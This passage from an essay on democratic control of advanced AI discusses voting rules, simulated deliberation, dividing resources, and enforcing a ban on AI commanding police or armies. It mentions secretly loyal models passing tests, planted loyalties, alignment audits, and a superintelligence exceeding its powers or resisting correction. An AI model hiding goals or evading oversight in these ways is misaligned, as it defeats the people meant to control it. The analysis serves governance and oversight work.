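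In Newberry and Ord's example, a woman choosing dinner gives 40% of the seats to a theory on which only human welfare matters, 30% to one that includes animals with backbones, 10% to one that includes all animals, and 20% to a ban on pork. The largest party wants the pork pie, because she would enjoy it most. Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to settle on lentil curry, which few of them like best but none strongly opposes.

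They get this result from a voting rule called proportional chances. The delegates bargain and vote, and each option then has a chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. For a public, the delegates could represent groups of voters. Suppose 60% want rapid automation and 40% want a halt. Each side values its own choice at 10, the other side's at 0, and a third option, tools, at 7. Under majority rule, the 60% get their first choice, worth 10 to them. Under proportional chances, the majority can expect 0.6 × 10 = 6 and the minority 0.4 × 10 = 4, so both do better by agreeing on tools. If the majority valued tools at only 5, it would prefer its 60% chance of getting rapid automation.

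Few people would want a lottery to decide whether to automate the economy. Newberry and Ord avoid this by having the delegates believe there will be a lottery, then choosing the option with the most votes. This works with imaginary delegates, but real voters would find out about the deception, and the majority would stop bargaining.

Cycles can also occur here, with every option losing to another, if three theories each hold a third of the seats and rank three options as the groups did earlier. Newberry and Ord admit that this is a major theoretical defect. Bundling many decisions together would reduce the problem, because delegates could concede on issues that matter less to them in return for ones that matter more, but bundling every decision would be impossibly complex. A real parliament has the same difficulty, though it can revisit a question after an election.

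### Simulated deliberation

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, proposed a way to start on Yudkowsky's idea with existing language models. Leike (2023), in *Building towards Coherent Extrapolated Volition with language models*, describes four steps:

1. Collect questions on which people's values differ, such as how a chatbot should discuss abortion.
2. Pay people from varied backgrounds to discuss them with help from AI assistants, and record the discussions.
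3. Train a model to imitate each participant, using a page or two about that person's life and opinions.
4. For each new question, have copies of the model with different backgrounds discuss it, then combine their conclusions.

Simulated panels are attractive because they scale. A reasonably representative panel of real people costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a chatbot may be asked millions of questions about values. Leike imagines a button beside every ChatGPT answer that lets a user object and start a simulated panel. The user could read the whole discussion or join in, and human reviewers could then look at the disputed answer.

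The last step again requires combining conflicting views. Leike suggests letting the simulated people argue until they compromise, holding an ordinary vote, or using quadratic voting. In quadratic voting, each person has a budget of credits, and casting *n* votes on one question takes *n*² credits. A minority can therefore gain extra influence on what it cares about most, though each additional vote takes more credits than the last. Real voters might secretly sell their votes, but the designers of a simulation can prevent this. Leike concedes that the result depends heavily on the method and that a bad one could ruin it, so he recommends trying several.

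Leike also admits that most people would take no part, that the model might fall back on stereotypes, and that nobody would be to blame for a bad decision. The best test, comparing simulated panels with real ones, is also the most expensive. Google DeepMind's later agents at least interviewed the people they spoke for, whereas Leike's model would guess what someone from a certain background might say.

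Leike wants people to keep making the important decisions themselves. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) goes further and argues for keeping language models well away from formal democratic decisions, partly because people need fair and transparent procedures to reconcile their competing interests. A simulated panel could still help identify which of a chatbot's answers a real panel should examine. But if it replaced the vote on superintelligence, the public would not have been consulted.

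### A long reflection

Ord and MacAskill have both supported a "long reflection", in which humanity would make itself safe from catastrophe and then take as long as it needed to work out what kind of future it wanted before doing anything irreversible. Unlike Yudkowsky's proposal, this would leave the thinking to people, who could argue and change their minds over generations.

MacAskill argues that a good process of reflection is preferable to a fixed set of values because a process that starts out somewhat wrong may correct itself, while people or AI systems with somewhat wrong values will probably try to preserve them. His practical suggestions include slowing AI's rapid self-improvement and delaying large-scale settlement of space.

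A long reflection would need someone to stop impatient countries and companies from acting early. Whoever had that power could bring about lock-in, or never declare the reflection over. MacAskill also warns that AI might produce misguided ideas so catchy that people converge on them. He thinks the United States and China would each be tempted to speed up secretly while the other waited, though he expects spying to make this hard to hide. A limited reflection is more plausible, in which countries postpone only a few irreversible steps while medicine and ordinary life carry on.

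### Dividing the future

People may still disagree after centuries of reflection, and on some questions they wouldn't need to agree. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant) discusses a method that philanthropists already use to distribute billions of dollars. A donor who is unsure which moral theory is right splits the money between the causes the theories recommend, in proportion to how likely each theory seems. Societies could divide land, computing power or distant stars between groups in a similar way.

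Trade could make the division better for everyone. Suppose half of humanity wants to keep the solar system largely unspoiled, and the other half wants to fill space with thriving societies. If they split the solar system and the stars equally, each gets about half of what it wants. If instead the first half decides about the solar system and the second about the stars, both get nearly everything they want.

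By default, the division would be much less fair. MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely that whichever country or company reaches resources in space first will keep them indefinitely, which he calls "seizers keepers". The Sun gives out about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so whoever collects it first could soon dominate everyone else. He doesn't claim to know what should replace this arrangement. Equal shares for everyone alive would leave out future generations, and equal shares for digital people would reward whoever made the most copies.

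Dividing power among individuals early could also be a mistake. Yudkowsky objects to starting with a system that gives each individual their own wish, because a collective system can later hand power to individuals, but individuals with entrenched rights might never agree to give it up.

Some futures can't coexist. If one community builds a misaligned superintelligence, its neighbours may die too, even across a border. Other people would also object to cruelty wherever it happened, including the creation of digital minds that suffer. Communities would therefore need some common limits. A permitted set suits this well because it can rule out a few things everywhere and let each community choose among the rest. Enforcing the limits between countries would be harder. For the AGI-enforced treaties MacAskill describes, each side would have to verify that all of the other side's military and police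 AI was loyal to the treaty, which would require a much better understanding of the internal workings of AI systems.

The world also can't split the decision about whether to build superintelligence in proportion to opinion. If 60% of people want to build it and 40% don't, building it gives the 40% no part of the halt they wanted. Decisions about distant stars can wait. MacAskill suggests a clause in new space laws requiring international agreement before anyone claims resources beyond the solar system. He thinks this might meet little resistance now, while almost nobody in government expects to need it.

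## Making a public decision bind and keeping it open to change

A public can agree on limits for AI, and companies, officials and armies may still ignore them. Suppose a country's voters approve a rule in a binding referendum that says "No AI may command police or soldiers without human authority." António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wants a similar rule worldwide. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council on 24 November that humans must always retain control over life-and-death decisions. He also repeated his call for a legally binding agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. The country's rule also covers less deadly orders, such as orders to make an arrest or set up a roadblock. It is harder to enforce than most rules because it mainly restrains the government, which normally does the enforcing.

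### One rule, from vote to sanction

Parliament first has to turn the sentence into a statute, and the words "command" and "human authority" make this difficult. A system that suggests which streets to patrol doesn't formally command anyone, but it does in practice if officers get into trouble for ignoring it. If a duty officer has to approve 300 AI-written orders an hour, he has 12 seconds for each, so he authorises them all without really deciding anything. A careful statute would name the rank of the person who decides, guarantee that person the reasons for each order and enough time to refuse it, and require a record of refusals. A year without a single refusal would be a good reason for parliament to look closer. A government that disliked the referendum result could write a much vaguer law and still claim to have obeyed the voters.

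A regulator could then license the systems, allowing a company to sell AI to the police or army only if the software can't send an order before an authorised person approves it. Licensing can weaken over time. *How to Make AI Serve the Public*, the campaigning group One Project's plan for public control of AI, gives the example of American radio. Broadcasters had binding duties as "public trustees" of the airwaves, but over several decades the industry lobbied away every meaningful one.

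The state both regulates police and military AI and buys it. According to One Project, the US Department of War declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" for refusing to remove safety guardrails, yet accepted nearly identical terms from a competitor. If that account is right, a government can punish a supplier for insisting on a condition and then buy elsewhere. The statute should therefore bind the buyer as well as the seller. It should also apply to systems the army builds for itself, which a licence to sell would not cover.

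The developer then writes the requirement into its model rules. Davidson and colleagues' Forethought report on AI-enabled coups recommends such rules, including that AI systems follow the law and refuse to help anyone get round security. They admit that it is unclear how a system should interpret the law when different parties make contradictory claims. After a disputed election, two people might each claim to be commander-in-chief. Both are human, so a model could obey either one without breaking the voters' rule. The model may also fail to recognise what it is helping with. An order to move one patrol looks innocent, but a hundred such orders might surround parliament with troops. Davidson and colleagues therefore want the model to refuse suspicious requests and people to review logs of how each user behaves over time.

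Outside evaluators can test the finished system by staging an emergency in which an impatient general tells it to act before anyone has approved the order. But a secretly loyal system could pass such a test, so Davidson and colleagues also want "alignment audits", which search a model for hidden objectives. The auditors would need access to the model's internal workings, its training data and ideally the training code with its history of changes. The training data seems especially important, judging by the tests with planted loyalties.

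The police might also run a different version of the model than the auditors examined. To prevent this, inspectors can take a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the numbers that make up the model, and check later that it still matches. A match shows that nobody has changed the model since the audit, but not that the model was honest at the time.

Finally, somebody has to punish violations. A court could fine the developer, the regulator could withdraw its licence, and prosecutors could charge officials who let the system give orders by itself. These penalties work only if people still obey the courts. If a president has used AI-controlled robots to occupy the courthouse, the court can't enforce them. The rule exists to keep armed force in the hands of people who can refuse an illegal order, and those same people would have to enforce it. Quick, certain penalties for small violations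 may therefore protect the rule better than a life sentence for a coup. For example, an officer who lets the system dispatch one patrol without approval should be disciplined that week.

### Safeguards outside the government's control

A government determined to break the rule could replace the regulator and perhaps the prosecutors, so other people need to be able to notice and resist. Davidson and colleagues recommend telling legislators from every major party what the most capable systems can do and how officials use them. They also suggest configuring AI systems to alert independent bodies when someone asks for help with a coup. Inside AI companies, different teams should control different stages of development, and no senior executive should be able to access an unguarded model alone.

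They also want armies to buy AI from several suppliers, and they want no single person to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. The limit on one person's share would have to be very low, since a tenth of the forces can be enough for a coup. If three companies each supplied a third of an army's robots, one disloyal third would be more than enough, unless the other two-thirds resisted. The statute would have to specify when they should resist and who could order them to.

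Sharing access to capable AI would also make it harder for one group to gain an overwhelming advantage. How widely to share depends on the capability. Davidson and colleagues would usually give everyone AI that is good at political strategy, since an opposition party needs it as much as a president does. They would give hacking tools first to the people who secure critical systems, and would keep weapons design restricted, with oversight by several public bodies. Merging all frontier work into one national project would make an overwhelming advantage easier to gain. It might improve security and ease the race between companies, but the army would then depend on a single supplier, and no outsider would know enough to audit the project.

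Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but they say the leader would need another party's agreement to undo some of them, such as contract terms built into the technology. They also think leaders might not consider seizing power unless an easy opportunity appeared.

Controlling computing power can help enforce some decisions, but it does little to enforce this one. Inspectors can find a large training run because it needs thousands of expensive chips, but they can't tell from the chips whether a model writes letters or commands a police force. A police force could also use a model trained years ago. Controlling chips is much more useful for enforcing a halt to superintelligence. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, governments would locate existing chips, track new ones, and ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent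 of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research, because better training methods would soon make the treaty's limit on computing power largely ineffective unless it were updated. In a rough calculation where each chip usefully performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, 16 chips would need about two years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations. But they cite an estimate that better methods cut the operations needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. After three years at that rate, the same 16 chips could train an equally capable model in about four weeks.

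One Project also wants the public to own part of every large AI company, with enough votes to govern it. The public's stake could be a "golden share", which usually lets its holder veto certain decisions. A public shareholder could block the sale of a police system that lacked human approval, whereas a regulator might learn of the sale only afterwards. To stop the government of the day from controlling the shares, One Project would give them to independent institutions that answer to citizens. It expects the best opportunity to acquire shares to come when an AI company needs a bailout.

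Ownership could also make the public less willing to restrict AI. One Project wants to pay for public services out of an AI dividend, and points to Alaska's oil fund as proof that people fight to keep institutions that share wealth with them. Voters who relied on an AI dividend might be slower to support a ban that reduced it.

### Expiry dates and new votes

A binding decision creates the opposite danger, that people can't change it once they know better. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill suggests that major new laws and institutions should lapse after a set period, such as 20 years, unless people reauthorise them. He quotes Thomas Jefferson's view that every law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years", because the earth belongs to the living. The deadline could also depend on how much computation AI systems had done, since a lot might happen in 20 years if AI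 sped up research.

Temporary agreements can be easier to reach, too. Intelsat, an international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began in the 1960s under interim agreements. Talks on permanent agreements started after five years, and the permanent agreements took effect four years later. MacAskill thinks the short commitment helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

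For anything that could help someone seize power, it seems safer to put an expiry date on permissions than on the ban itself. If the ban on AI command lapsed after ten years, a president who wanted robot soldiers would only have to delay the renewal vote. If the ban stayed in force and every exception to it expired, the president would have to win a vote to keep the robots.

Staged permission applies this idea in small steps. The country might let AI direct unarmed rescue drones for two years, publish what went wrong, and then vote on whether to continue or to add traffic control. Each stage would end unless voters renewed it. Scher and colleagues want their treaty to begin and end in stages. Countries would start with openness and confidence-building and accept a full halt only later. The conditions for lifting the halt might include a years-long record of solving alignment problems and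 strong controls on misuse. Stages work only if the country can still go back, so it would have to keep enough trained officers to replace the AI.

The amendment procedure determines how large a minority can keep a rule that has lost support. If changing the ban takes a two-thirds majority, just over a third of voters can preserve it indefinitely. With a simple majority, voters could repeal it after one frightening month. A compromise is to require two simple majorities several years apart, with an election in between. A steady majority would eventually get its way, but a sudden panic or a well-funded campaign probably wouldn't be enough to change the ban.

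Some choices would take away the power to choose again. Suppose 70% of voters wanted to give an AI irrevocable command of the army. Allowing this would respect the present majority but leave their children with no say. Jefferson's argument therefore supports at least one lasting limit, that no generation may abolish the next one's vote. The country could make the rules that protect elections, and those that keep the armed forces under human control so they can't be used to cancel elections, much harder to change than its ordinary AI laws.

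This still restricts later generations. People in 2100 might have excellent reasons to trust AI officers more than human ones, and might see the old rule as a prejudice. Making the rule hard to amend handles this better than banning amendment. It also matters who enforces the rule, because human judges and soldiers can eventually abandon a constitution that almost everyone rejects, whereas an AGI built to enforce it might never let them do so. A country that wants to protect democracy for a very long time should be wary of using an AGI this way, even for a rule it is sure about.

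### Six tests for a more capable authority

The country might still be tempted to let an AI do some of the enforcing, for instance by checking every police order for human approval. Rost tests whether a system far more capable than people could properly hold even a limited power like this. He imagines an arrangement in which a constitution restricts the system to a few tasks, people can suspend or dissolve it, and its authority ends unless they renew it. Even assuming that the system is at least trying to do its job, he finds that it fails four of six tests.

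| Test | What it requires | Result | Could better design repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can understand and assess the reasons for its decisions | Fails | No, it needs new theory |
| Accountability | It explains itself and faces consequences | Depends on technical progress | |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Depends on technical progress | |
| Non-domination | People can effectively contest its power | Fails | No, it needs new theory |
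| Subsidiarity | It handles only what lower levels of government can't | Fails | Perhaps, with limits that courts enforce |
| Resilience | Government still works if it breaks down | Fails | Perhaps, with several systems checking one another |

Whether the failure on legitimacy can be fixed depends on why people can't follow the system's reasoning. If researchers only lack the tools to read it, they may develop them, and Rost accepts that the failure would then become a technical problem. If the reasoning is beyond any human mind, no tool will help. He describes a milder case from 2016, when Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult a secret algorithm that predicted whether offenders would commit more crimes, as long as it didn't determine the sentence. Judges can observe that limit because they can still think a case through for themselves. An officer who approved orders from a vastly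 more capable system might not be able to do the same, and "human authority" would then mean only signing the orders.

The danger with subsidiarity is that the system's powers keep growing. Legislators who see it do one job well may give it another, and each transfer would be democratic. The system might also exceed its powers in a crisis, and people might approve afterwards because it succeeded. The boundaries between jobs are also vague. A system that checks police orders could reasonably request access to the intelligence behind them, and then a role in collecting it.

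Rost compares corrigibility to the Roman dictatorship, which gave an official full power in an emergency for at most six months. Cincinnatus took the post in 458 BC, ended the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. But other Romans could have made trouble for him if he had stayed, and people may not be able to do the same to a superintelligence.

Rost's most useful point is that safeguards can fail together. If a central bank explains itself badly, legislators can still question its governor and appoint another. Suppose three checks each miss one abuse in five. If they work independently, all three miss the same abuse less than 1% of the time. If they all depend on people understanding the system, and nobody does, an abuse could escape all three 20% of the time. Likewise, in ordinary human enforcement, a regulator, an auditor and a parliamentary committee that all rely on one company's test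 results provide much less protection than they seem to.

Rost's tests come from democratic theory, so one might object that a superintelligence was bound to fail them. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results, which suggests the tests aren't rigged. Someone who judges governments only by outcomes could still prefer the superintelligence, but would need an independent way to tell whether the outcomes were good.

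### Beyond one country's borders

A national rule on AI command would not bind a neighbouring country whose robot army could act without waiting for anyone's approval. Generals in the country with the rule would soon argue that it put their soldiers at a disadvantage. International agreement would make the rule much easier to keep.

The signatories of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from 9 November 2026, promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, faster warnings about serious incidents, and safe channels for whistleblowers. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, as the first signatories. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine companies and nine governments,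 adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone.

The developers also commit to mechanisms for shutting down models "within their control", including during training and internal use. That promise is concrete, but it wouldn't cover a copy running on an army's own computers. Their promise on independent evaluation is weaker, since it applies only where "appropriate and proportionate to the risk". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the declaration contains no shared risk limits and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak. It also reports that the United States and China, the countries with the most advanced AI industries, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

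Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a worldwide framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants also wanted support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control. A year is very fast for a treaty, but the swarms of AI agents that Amodei warned about could arrive sooner. The industry is also divided, and The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) notes that the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed.

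One Project proposes a Global AI Assembly, or GAIA, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Citizens' assemblies would decide what AI should serve and which risks are unacceptable, and experts would turn those decisions into technical standards. National governments would do most of the enforcing, through chip controls, regulation, taxes and lawsuits. One Project argues that GAIA could work without China, because a few democracies control the supply of advanced chips.

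Whether that is enough depends on the decision. Those democracies could refuse chips to companies that broke GAIA's rules. They couldn't stop Chinese developers from training models on chips they already had or that China could make itself, and Scher and colleagues insist that a halt to superintelligence must include every country. One Project is also too optimistic about assemblies. It describes the French climate convention's recommendations as binding, although the government dropped or weakened most of them.

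Landemore expects less from enforcement, since her global charter would rely on reputation, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does. Relying on reputation is most plausible when violations are visible and the government cares what others think. Robots firing on a crowd would cause an outcry, but nobody abroad would see an officer approving orders every 12 seconds. A charter could still lead to binding treaties, as the Declaration did, but that may take too long for AI. Governments adopted the two human rights treaties in 1966, 18 years after the Declaration, and they took effect in 1976.

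### Does enforcement create the power it is supposed to prevent?

Anyone with enough power to stop others from misusing AI might misuse that power. Scher and colleagues accept that parts of their proposed treaty are open to abuse, since it would require gathering AI hardware in monitored places, watching training runs and keeping track of researchers. A government could use these powers against its critics.

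They reply that the present course is worse, because perhaps one to ten people would control an aligned superintelligence if a company built one today. They add that governments already inspect nuclear sites and restrict nuclear research, and that narrow powers, openness and shared international control would limit abuse. The comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is close. If it is decades away, people would live under the surveillance for a long time before it prevented anything, which strengthens the case for starting with milder measures.

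Dividing the work among several bodies would help more than trusting a single enforcer. One could set the rules, another could inspect and a third could punish, each with powers that expire. GAIA would separate citizens' decisions from technical work, but the same organisation would convene the assemblies, write the standards, hold the public's shares and distribute the wealth. It would therefore profit from the companies it regulated. Having separate institutions hold the shares and write the standards would remove that conflict of interest but slow decisions.

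The powers given to inspectors of military AI need particular care, because the inspectors would see inside every system at once. They could have permission to read logs but no technical means of sending orders, and could report to a committee that includes members of the opposition.

The objection is more serious for some public decisions than for others. Enforcing a worldwide halt means searching for hidden chips and finding out what scientists are working on, in countries that may not want inspectors. Enforcing the rule on AI command means inspecting police forces and an army, which already keep records and answer to the state. It gives officials no new power over private citizens and takes some power away from those who command these forces.
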